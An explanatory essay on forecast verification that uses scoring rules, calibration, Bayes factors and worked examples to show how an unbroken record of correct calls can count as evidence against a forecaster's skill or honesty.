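# When an unbroken record of correct calls is evidence against a forecaster

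## Calls, probabilities and scores

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists developed it in the nineteenth century to find out how good their warnings were. Economists, psychologists and websites that run forecasting tournaments later adopted the same methods, and researchers now apply them to AI systems that put probabilities on events in the news. People mostly use the results to decide how much to trust a forecaster next time, assuming that a better record deserves more trust. That assumption usually holds, but it can fail when a record has no mistakes.

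Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions. On each she picks the side she thinks more likely and gives it a probability of 80%, and all ten turn out her way. Her calls were perfect, but someone who gives ten events 80% each should expect only about eight of them to happen. She may have been lucky, or she may have known more than she let on, in which case her probabilities were too low. The record may also have little to do with what she knew, because someone chose the questions, or chose her, after the outcomes were known.

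### What a hit rate leaves out

A call is the side of a yes-or-no question that a forecaster thinks more likely, such as that the bill will pass or that the team will lose. A probability forecast also states how likely that side is. You can turn a probability into a call by checking whether it is above or below 50%, but you can't recover the probability from the call. The hit rate is the share of calls that turned out correct, so it depends only on the calls. Papers on AI forecasting usually label it "accuracy", and, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) notes, "Accuracy throws away the magnitude of a forecast".

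In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the paper behind a benchmark that tests AI models on live prediction-market questions, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) illustrate the loss with two forecasters and an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both forecasts count as a "yes" call, so both forecasters have a hit rate of 60%, even though Alice has the probability exactly right and Bob is certain of something that fails to happen 40% of the time.

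A hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who predicts every sunrise has a hit rate of 100% but has shown no skill. In the best-known real case, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published in 1884 the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of the 2,803 pooled forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

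Finley did know something about tornadoes, though. They appeared on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, which is under 2%, but on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one. Doing that much better than chance takes knowledge of the weather, yet his share of correct calls was still lower than if he had forecast "no tornado" every time.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested AI forecasters on 965 questions drawn from news events, only 28.5% of which resolved "yes". Answering "no" to every question would have produced a hit rate of 71.5%. A hit rate therefore means little until we know what a sensible person with no knowledge of the subject would have scored on the same questions. The same applies to the record of ten correct calls out of ten, because the questions could have been as hard to predict as elections or as easy as sunrises.

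### Calibration and discrimination

A single forecast of 80% is hard to fault, because if the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can reply that she gave that outcome a 20% chance. Wheatcroft (2019) says more generally, in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, that scores for probability forecasts are meaningful only over many forecasts and outcomes.

Calibration, which can be checked over many forecasts, is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when he says 60%, on 30% of the days when he says 30%, and so on. A poorly calibrated forecaster may be overconfident, stating probabilities further from 50% than his rate of being right warrants, such as saying 95% and being right 80% of the time. He may also be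 underconfident, stating probabilities too close to 50%, such as saying 80% and being right 95% of the time.

The ten-call record shows a gap of 20 points on the underconfident side, since the forecaster said 80% and the observed frequency was 100%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some gap is normal on ten questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events 80% each will see exactly eight of them happen only about 30% of the time.

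Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing much. Suppose it rains in a town on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. Another says 90% on 50 of the mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days; she says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, because only her forecasts show discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

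Calibration can even favour the less useful forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred does become pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be, but her calibration looks worse because one of her five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%, and none of the rest did. Part of the trouble is again the small number of questions, since five forecasts cannot come true 10% of the time.

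### The Brier score and the log score

A good score should take in both calibration and discrimination, and it should give the forecaster no reason to say anything other than what she thinks. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had that second requirement in mind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to work out the weather. The score now named after him is, for one question,

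Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the event happens, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a whole record is the average over its questions, and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.)

The main alternative is the log score:

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

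Here higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that both sign conventions are in use and that most recent work puts a minus in front so that lower is better, so it helps to check the sign when reading other papers. They also mention two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score.

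At 80%, a hit has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a miss 0.8² = 0.64. The log scores are −0.22 for the hit and −1.61 for the miss. The two scores differ most when a forecast at or near 100% misses. A miss has a Brier score of 0.98 at 99% and 1, the worst possible, at 100%. The log score for a miss is −4.61 at 99% and minus infinity at 100%, so a single miss at 100% makes a forecaster's average log score minus infinity, and no later forecasts can raise it.

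The ten-call record, all hits, has an average Brier score of 0.04. If the forecaster's probabilities had been right, her expected score would have been 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Her actual score was four times better than this, an oddity that one can see only by comparing the two.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose she believes the probability is q and states p. Her expected score is

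q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than her real belief makes her expected score worse. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and calculus shows that it too is best only at p = q.

The hit rate has no such penalty. If she believes 80%, her expected hit rate is 80% whether she states 51%, 80% or 99%, because all three produce the same call. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore class the hit rate as proper but not strictly proper. An honest report gets the best expected score, but other reports can match it. Strict propriety is the useful property, and "proper scoring rule" often means a strictly proper one. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who correctly believes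 that an event has an 80% chance.

| Stated probability | Expected hit rate | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 80% | 0.244 | −0.68 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.160 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.196 | −0.93 |

Both proper scores rank 80% first, but the Brier score penalizes retreating to 51% more than exaggerating to 99%, while the log score does the opposite. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so evaluators have to choose a score that suits their purpose. The choice may also affect how a forecaster develops. Turtel and colleagues trained one AI model separately on each of five strictly proper scores. The version trained on the Brier score ended with the best Brier score, and the version trained on the log score had the best log score and the smallest calibration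 error. The differences were small, and the main comparison used a single training run per score, so this evidence is tentative.

Proper scores do not correct for the difficulty of the questions. If an event happens with frequency b, a forecaster who states b every time gets an average Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.09 when b is 10%, though the forecaster shows no insight into individual cases either way. Yates gives an example of two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's. The first would have scored 0.09 by writing "10%" on every chart, while the second did slightly better than the score of about 0.25 that would have come from writing "45%" on every chart.

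Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of questions. When no rivals have answered the same questions, a forecaster can be compared with the base rate instead. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this, comparing each AI model with a forecast that ignores the content of every question. Market prices are a tougher standard. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, Yang and colleagues found that prediction-market prices had a Brier score of 0.187 and an average calibration gap of 0.069. Llama-4-Scout, an AI model from Meta, had a slightly smaller calibration gap of 0.060 but a clearly worse Brier score of 0.219.

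### The Bayes factor

Scores measure how good a record is, but they do not by themselves show what produced it. The standard tool for that is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the record is under one explanation than under another. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys.

A bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 are ordinary and one has heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random, flips it five times and gets five heads. The two-headed coin always produces that result, while an ordinary coin produces it with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the Bayes factor in favour of the two-headed coin is 32.

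That does not make the coin probably two-headed. The rule, which Morey, in *Odds and probabilities using BayesFactor*, sets out for users of his statistics software, is

odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before the evidence

Before any flips, the odds that the coin was two-headed were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 32 gives 32 to 99, a probability of about 24%. Five heads are strong evidence for a two-headed coin, but the coin is still more likely to be ordinary because two-headed coins were so rare in the bag.

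When two forecasters put probabilities on the same series of events, the gap between their total log scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The two explanations can be scored as forecasters in this way. "Two-headed" gave heads 100% five times, for a total log score of 0, and "ordinary" gave heads 50% five times, for a total of −3.47. The difference, 3.47, is the natural logarithm of 32, which is the Bayes factor between them.

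A Bayes factor compares two explanations, and changing one of them can change which one the evidence favours. Suppose the alternative to the two-headed coin is a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The bent coin gives five heads in a row with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, so the factor in favour of the two-headed coin drops from 32 to about 3. Against an ordinary coin, the same five heads favour the bent coin by about 10 to 1. So although the bent coin usually lands heads, an unbroken run of heads can be evidence for or against it, depending on what other coin might have been in the bag.

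## How a perfect record can lower the odds of skill

Ten hits out of ten are what we would hope to see from a good forecaster, but also what we would expect from someone who deletes her mistakes. A correct call that keeps a record perfect may therefore lower our opinion of a forecaster. This bears on how evidence supports general laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel, who drew on the work of Jean Nicod, thought that a white swan confirms the law that all swans are white. In *The White Shoe is a Red Herring*, the statistician I. J. Good rejected the principle that a case of a hypothesis supports the hypothesis. Forecasting records suggest that he was right.

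### When a record counts against a hypothesis

The Bayes factor gives an exact condition. A record E lowers the probability of a hypothesis H if, and only if,

P(E | H) < P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of getting that record if H is true. "Not H" covers all the rival explanations together. The right-hand side is therefore an average over the rivals, in which each counts in proportion to how probable it was before the record came in. A rival that predicts the record perfectly may do H no harm if it is rare, because other rivals that predict the record badly pull the average down.

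A record also can't count against a hypothesis that made it certain, since no average of probabilities exceeds 1. Only a miss can count against the hypothesis that a forecaster is never wrong. But people usually believe something more modest, such as that she is calibrated, that she is able (right much more often than a coin would be), or just that she is honest (her record includes all her calls, and she made them before anyone knew the answers). None of these makes ten hits certain, so ten hits can count against any of them, and the same record may count against one and in favour of another.

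### The ten-call record under four explanations

Take the forecaster who gives ten events 80% each and is right every time. She may be calibrated, or she may be underconfident, with a true hit rate of 95%. She may know nothing and be right half the time, like someone flipping a coin. Or the record may have been bound to be perfect, for instance because somebody dropped the misses. The starting probabilities in the table are assumptions for the sake of the example. The questions are independent, so the chances of the separate hits multiply. (If one event could settle several questions at once, ten hits would be weaker evidence.)

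| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of ten hits | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated at 80% | 60% | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Underconfident, true rate 95% | 20% | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| Coin-flipper | 15% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Arranged, bound to be perfect | 5% | 100% | 21.3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the sum of all four products. For the calibrated forecaster, 0.60 × 0.107 is 0.0644. The four products add up to 0.2343, and 0.0644 is 27.5% of that.

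The record counts heavily against calibration. A calibrated forecaster had an 11% chance of ten hits, while the three rivals together had a 42% chance. The possibility of cheating explains little of this. If we ruled out an arranged record and shared its 5% among the other hypotheses in proportion, the probability that she is calibrated would still fall from 63% to 35%, because the 95% forecaster is much more likely to get ten hits. With an arranged record included, the probability that she is honest also falls, from 95% to 79%.

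Ability here includes both the calibrated and the underconfident forecaster, and its probability falls slightly, from 80% to 79%. Ten hits had a 23% chance if the forecaster was able and a 25% chance under the other two explanations taken together, so the record is slight evidence against ability.

The probability of ability rises from 80% to 87% after three hits, then falls to 79% after ten, 61% after twenty and 24% after fifty. The first few hits mostly rule out the coin-flipper, who starts out three times as probable as the arranged record. After three hits, the coin-flipper is down to 3% and the arranged record is up to 9%. From then on, the main alternative to ability is the arranged record, which makes every hit certain, so each further hit slightly lowers the relative probability of even a forecaster who is right 95% of the time.

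If she had been right nine times out of ten, the probability that she had ability would be 99%, because a miss rules out the possibility that her record was bound to be perfect. Calibration would again be the most likely explanation, at 71%. On these assumptions, a forecaster with one mistake deserves more trust than one with none.

The next table helps show how far to trust such figures. It varies the starting probability of an arranged record and keeps the probabilities of the other three explanations in the same proportions to one another.

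| Arranged record, before | Ability before | After 3 hits | After 10 hits | After 20 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% | 87% | 79% | 61% |
| 10% | 76% | 79% | 64% | 43% |

Ten hits lower the probability of ability only if the starting probability of an arranged record is above about 4.5%, so the example's 5% is just above the threshold. For twenty hits the threshold is about 1.7%. The result also depends on the other starting probabilities. If the calibrated and the underconfident forecaster each started at 40%, ten hits would raise the probability of ability from 80% to 85%. If there were no coin-flipper and his 15% went to the calibrated forecaster, the probability of ability would fall from the first hit, dropping from 95% to 80% after ten, because there would be no ignorant forecaster for the hits to rule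 out.

### Pots, witnesses and judges

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied the same effect in measurements and testimony. Their model relies mainly on what they call a hidden failure state, a rare condition in which the test nearly always gives the same result, whichever answer is correct. Each repeat of that result makes it more likely that the test has failed.

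The paper begins with an imaginary clay pot from Roman times, dug up in Britain and equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay. It is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones, so each positive result multiplies the odds of a British origin by 7/3. If nothing else affected the results, ten positives in a row would make a British origin almost certain.

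Now suppose that 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element during manufacture. These pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. It drops to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, and eventually falls back toward its starting value of 50%. An ordinary British pot has only a 0.08% chance of testing positive twenty times in a row, while a pot from one of these workshops has a 12% chance. From the sixteenth positive on, the pot is more likely than not to have come from one of these workshops, in which case the tests are not evidence of where it was made.

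An identity parade works the same way. Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime, in which 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present. They put the chance of picking an innocent suspect at 13%, assuming that witnesses who choose wrongly choose at random among six people. They then supposed that a parade is occasionally biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses in a biased parade choose him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

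If 1% of identity parades are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

These numbers are startling partly because witnesses are so unreliable. If each witness recognizes the culprit only half the time, a long unanimous run is very improbable in an honest identity parade, so bias soon becomes the better explanation. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time can make far more correct calls in a row before her record looks suspicious, given the same starting probability that the results were arranged.

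The paper also applies the model to an old rule of Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin acquitted anyone whom all the judges found guilty. Most capital cases had 23 judges. Gunn and colleagues assumed that a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is 99% when 20 of the 23 judges vote to convict. It falls to 79% with 22 votes and 59% with all 23.

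So the rule would have thrown out the least trustworthy convictions, but that may not be why it existed. The Talmud passage quoted in the paper gives a procedural reason: the court must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The judges also talked to one another, as the paper acknowledges, so their votes were not independent in the way the calculation requires.

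The last example in the paper shows confidence levelling off instead of falling. Cryptographers often need to know whether a very large number is prime, and the Rabin–Miller test lets a non-prime through at most one time in four. Repeating it 64 times should cut the risk to one in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can change the program so that it passes every number, and the chance of this after a month in ordinary memory is about 2.6 in ten trillion. Repeating the test can't reduce the risk below that. Because a prime number always passes, further passes can't lower confidence that the number is prime, but they eventually stop raising it.

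### What the argument depends on

A perfect record lowers the odds of skill only if a rival explanation makes that record more likely than skill does. Without one, more hits always raise the odds. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, analysed a long series of witnesses who all report the same ordinary event. He assumed that each witness errs independently, with a probability somewhere between 0 and 20%, and he included no shared cause of error. In his model, the longer the witnesses agree, the more reliable they appear. He concludes that when one of them reports something unusual, the report has about an even chance of being true, however many ordinary reports came before it. His arithmetic is compatible with that of Gunn and colleagues, but he and they disagree about whether the model should include a shared cause of error, and more unanimous testimony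 cannot settle that disagreement.

Selective reporting is surely a possible explanation for a forecaster's perfect record, because people do drop bad calls and readers hear about successful forecasters more often than failed ones. An obvious objection is that the starting probability given to this explanation is a guess. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote an influential textbook on probability, faced the same difficulty in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a card-guessing experiment, a Mrs Gloria Stewart had reportedly been right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts. With a one-in-five chance of guessing each card, she would have been expected to get about 7,420 right, and her score was almost 26 standard deviations above that.

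Jaynes agreed that luck could not explain this, and still didn't believe in telepathy. He grouped the other explanations under "deception", which included everything from honest slips in record-keeping to selective reporting and outright fraud. He thought each of them was more probable beforehand than telepathy, and they could produce the reported score just as easily. An even more sensational report would only have made readers surer of deception. He thought telepathy's supporters had to push the probability of deception below that of telepathy.

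He and a colleague had developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers did not believe them. He thought the same researchers would have accepted a claim of a 50% improvement at once. The doubters were persuaded after he and his colleague gave away their programs, which let anyone check the method on data of their own choosing. Similarly, another ten hits of the same kind may help a forecaster with a perfect record less than evidence about how the record was kept.

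The starting probability is a guess, but one we can investigate. If an independent party chose the questions in advance and stored every answer, 5% is probably far too high. With a starting probability of 0.1%, ten correct calls would raise the probability of skill above 99%. If the forecaster's publicist supplied the record, 5% is probably too low.

A less obvious assumption is that people with arranged records have little ability. The table above treats "arranged" and "able" as alternatives, so any probability assigned to one is unavailable to the other. But a good forecaster may also arrange her record. Suppose that 84% of arrangers are able, the same share as among everyone else. The probability of ability would then start at 84%, stand at 97% after ten hits and 94% after twenty, and gradually return to 84%, without ever falling below it. Gunn and colleagues make the corresponding point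 about pots. If 80% of the pots from the odd workshops were British, a long run of positive tests would lead to a probability of 80%. A perfect record can therefore make us doubt the evidence however able arrangers are, but it makes us think worse of the forecaster than before only if arrangers are less able than other people.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who is 99.6% confident that a software system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%. The mechanism that decides whether each test was a pass, which engineers call an oracle, may be faulty and overlook failures. The unbroken run of passes raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the system falls because the expert also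 believes that a faulty oracle tends to go with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with a less reliable system. Without those beliefs, a faulty oracle would only make the tests worthless.

Littlewood and Wright found the case by using a computer to search for suitable starting beliefs, and they left open whether real experts hold such beliefs. They also proved that tests without failures never reduce confidence that the system is perfect, because a perfect system is certain to pass.

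The assumption that seems weakest to me in most discussions of forecasting would be the one about what an arranged record looks like.

A careful cheat would leave some misses in. If each call in a rigged record has a 90% chance of appearing as a hit, rather than being certain to, ten hits raise the probability of ability from 80% to 91%. Nine hits out of ten also give 91%, so the miss no longer clears the forecaster of cheating. An unbroken run that continues indefinitely favours the explanation with the highest hit rate, which here is ability, at 95% against 90% for cheating. The failure state in the pot and parade examples also gives only 90% positives, but the honest tests and witnesses there give fewer, so the reversal still occurs.

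A cheat might instead know that a calibrated forecaster should be right about eight times in ten on calls made with 80% confidence, and so always show exactly eight hits. Ten out of ten would then rule out this kind of cheat, and eight out of ten would lower the probability of ability from 80% to 78%. A record is suspicious when it is the one a cheat would choose to show, and he would choose a perfect record only if perfection impressed his audience.

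The effect tends to be weaker in measurements of real agreement than in the thought experiments. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked AI models each question eight times, with the options in different orders. Two versions of a model called Jev chose the same answer all eight times on 58% to 59% of the questions, and 37% to 38% of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right than answers to the questions as a whole.

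*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) had models answer medical questions and then consult one another. It measured how often the level of agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 62% to 69% before the consultation and only 54% to 57% afterwards. In both studies, unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked, but neither found that it counted against the answer.

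### What ten hits suggest about the next call

Someone who has to act on the forecaster's next call may care less about explanations than about the chance that she will be right again. The oldest answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, sets out using Laplace's own example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that every hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable at the start. The chance of n hits in a row is then the average of θⁿ over all possible rates θ, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the chance of n + 1 hits by the chance of n hits gives

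P(next call is a hit) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten hits this is 11/12, or about 92%.

The rule assigns zero probability to her never being wrong, however long the run, because a rate of exactly 100% is a single point among infinitely many. Harold Jeffreys avoided this by giving that point half of the starting probability. Costa shows that n hits then favour a perfect rate over all the others by a Bayes factor of n + 1, which is 11 for the ten-call record, and that one miss reduces the probability of a perfect rate to zero. But an arranged record would also have a rate of 100%, so the formula can't be used to distinguish it from the record of an infallible forecaster.

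The rule of three estimates the highest plausible error rate after a record with no misses. If each call has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of no misses in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations may still have a complication rate as high as 1%.

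The approximation puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 30%, but it is inaccurate for as few as ten calls. The exact bound is 26%, so a forecaster with ten hits out of ten could have a true hit rate as low as 74%. The 80% she stated is within that range.

A Bayesian version of the bound is 24% if all rates are assumed equally probable at the start. However, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that other starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. With so few calls and no misses, the bound depends heavily on the starting assumption.

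Assuming the worst about a test can make people underestimate a danger, as a case from Winkler and colleagues shows. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. How likely she was to be ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. The rule of three's upper bound for false alarms implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the researchers' own best estimate implied 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to state what one actually believes, and the same applies to the probability that a record was arranged. Exaggerating that probability protects people from frauds, but it also leads them to ignore warnings from good forecasters.

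Together, the four explanations imply a probability that the next call will be correct. Suppose an outsider picks the question and records the result, and a forecaster whose record was arranged is right half the time under those conditions. The chance of a hit is then 77% before the ten calls and 81% after ten hits. It rises even though she is now less likely to be able, because if she is able, she is more likely than before to be the kind who is right 95% of the time. After twenty hits, the chance is back to 77%. If whoever arranged the first ten calls can also arrange the eleventh, the chance of another recorded hit after ten is 92%, almost exactly what the rule of succession gives.

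## Underconfidence: when the stated probabilities predicted misses

A forecaster who gives ten events 80% each should expect two misses. If she has none, her probabilities may have been too low. To see how strong the evidence against them is, suppose that they were right and that the questions were independent. The chance of no misses is then the product of the stated probabilities:

P(no misses) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

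where p₁ is the probability she gave her first call, p₂ her second, and so on. Every hit makes the product smaller, so a long enough run of hits is evidence against any stated probability below 100%. By convention, many researchers reject a hypothesis if it gave results as extreme as theirs less than a 5% chance. The table shows how many straight hits that takes.

| Stated probability | Straight hits needed | Chance of that many | Expected misses |
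|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 4.0% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 4.4% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% | 2.95 |

The expected number of misses is close to three in every row. If a forecaster should expect m misses, the chance that she has none is at most e⁻ᵐ, which is just under 5% when m is 3. This is the rule of three in reverse, and it also works when the probabilities vary. A quick way to check an unbroken record is to add up the chances of a miss that the forecaster gave on each call. If they come to three or more, the record fails the test.

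The ten-call record passes the test for underconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster making ten calls at 80% would expect two misses and has an 11% chance of none. No other result on those ten calls could fail the test either, since ten hits is the most extreme result possible. Overconfidence is easier to detect on so few calls, because a calibrated forecaster has only a 3.3% chance of five hits or fewer.

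The chance of a perfect record depends on the individual stated probabilities, not just their average. Ten calls at 80% have a 10.7% chance of all being right, but this falls to 9.0% if five are at 65% and five at 95%. Dependence between the questions can matter far more. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, imagines drawing one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tossing it ten times. Before the first toss, 60% is the right probability of heads for every toss, but all ten will land the same way.

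### Allowing for misses, and for looking early

A test that requires a perfect record often fails to detect underconfidence. Someone who says 80% but is right 95% of the time has only a 49% chance of getting through 14 calls without a miss. With 30 calls, the test can allow up to two misses, because a calibrated forecaster who says 80% has only a 4.4% chance of missing so few. This version detects the underconfident forecaster 81% of the time.

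These figures come from the exact binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of hits. The usual approximation, a bell curve with the same mean and spread, is unreliable for small samples. It gives a chance of about 6% for a result as good as ten hits out of ten, little more than half the true figure.

The exact test is valid only if someone fixes the number of calls beforehand, but people tend to notice a record when it looks remarkable. A calibrated forecaster who makes 100 calls at 80% has about a 60% chance of getting 14 in a row right somewhere among them. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but sees a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test would then be invalid because she chose when to test after seeing the data. If she waits,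 an opposite bias in the second half of the year may hide the first.

E-values (the "e" stands for expectation) measure evidence as winnings from a bet. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, worked out the bets for yes-or-no events. Suppose a sceptic thinks that our forecaster is right 95% of the time when she says 80%. He starts with £1 and bets all his money on every call, 95% on a hit and 5% on a miss, at odds that would be fair if her 80% were right. Each pound on a hit returns £1.25 if she is right, and each pound on a miss returns £5 if she is wrong. A hit therefore multiplies his money by 0.95 × 1.25, or about 1.19, and a miss multiplies it by 0.05 × 5, or 0.25.

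If her 80% is right, he expects to break even on every call, since 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1. By Ville's inequality, his chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. He can therefore check his total after every call, stop whenever he likes, and reject her probabilities at the 5% level if he reaches £20.

Ten hits turn his £1 into £5.58. This multiplier equals the Bayes factor for a true rate of 95% against 80%, which is 59.9% divided by 10.7%. He passes £20 only at the eighteenth straight hit, and a single miss would cancel the gains from about eight hits. How fast he reaches £20 depends on the hit rate he bets on.

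| Hit rate he bets on | Multiplier for a hit | Multiplier for a miss | Money after ten hits | Straight hits to reach £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.125 | 0.50 | £3.25 | 26 |
| 95% | 1.1875 | 0.25 | £5.58 | 18 |
| 99% | 1.2375 | 0.05 | £8.42 | 15 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 0 | £9.31 | 14 |

The last row reproduces the product test, so anyone can apply that test at any point as an unbroken record grows, as long as the count starts with the first call. But a sceptic who bets on 100% loses everything at the first miss, and he has to choose each bet before he knows how that call turns out. After ten hits he can switch to 100% for later calls, but he can't claim the higher winnings on the first ten.

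Common tests for comparing forecasters are designed to give false alarms 5% of the time, but Henzi and Ziegel found that the rate could reach 15% when users chose when to stop. E-values avoid this but are less likely to detect a real difference from the same amount of data. Henzi and Ziegel reached the same conclusions with both methods when they applied them to rainfall forecasts.

### Underconfidence and lack of ability

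A forecaster whose probabilities fail these tests may still be very good. Someone who says 80% and is right 95% of the time has an expected Brier score of

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.07

Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an expected score of 0.16. Saying 95% would improve the underconfident forecaster's score only to 0.0475, so her underconfidence worsens her score much less than a lower hit rate would.

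Underconfidence can still be expensive for people who rely on her. A business that would lose £100,000 if she is wrong might pay up to £20,000 for insurance, because her forecast puts the risk at 20%. If the risk is really 5%, the expected loss is only £5,000. Someone who knew her true hit rate could correct her forecasts by reading 80% as 95%, but nobody can correct the forecasts of a person who doesn't know which events will happen. Ten hits are too few to show how large the correction should be, and reading her 80% as 100% to match the record would produce an infinitely bad log score at the next miss.

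*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay in the Metaculus Journal, proposes comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score she should have expected if her probabilities were right. For a stated probability p, that expected score is p(1 − p). If the event really happens with probability r, the difference works out as

average actual score − expected score = −(r − p)(2p − 1)

For calls above 50%, the actual score minus the expected score is negative, meaning better than expected, when the true rate r is higher than the stated probability p. If r is 95% and p is 80%, the difference is −0.15 × 0.6, or −0.09. On the ten-call record, it is 0.04 − 0.16, or −0.12.

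This comparison adds nothing to the hit rate when every call has the same probability. It is more useful when the probabilities vary, because it combines them into one figure that gives more weight to confident calls. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary oracle whose Brier score is 0.085. A calibrated forecaster would get the same low score from questions easy enough to justify probabilities of about 91%.

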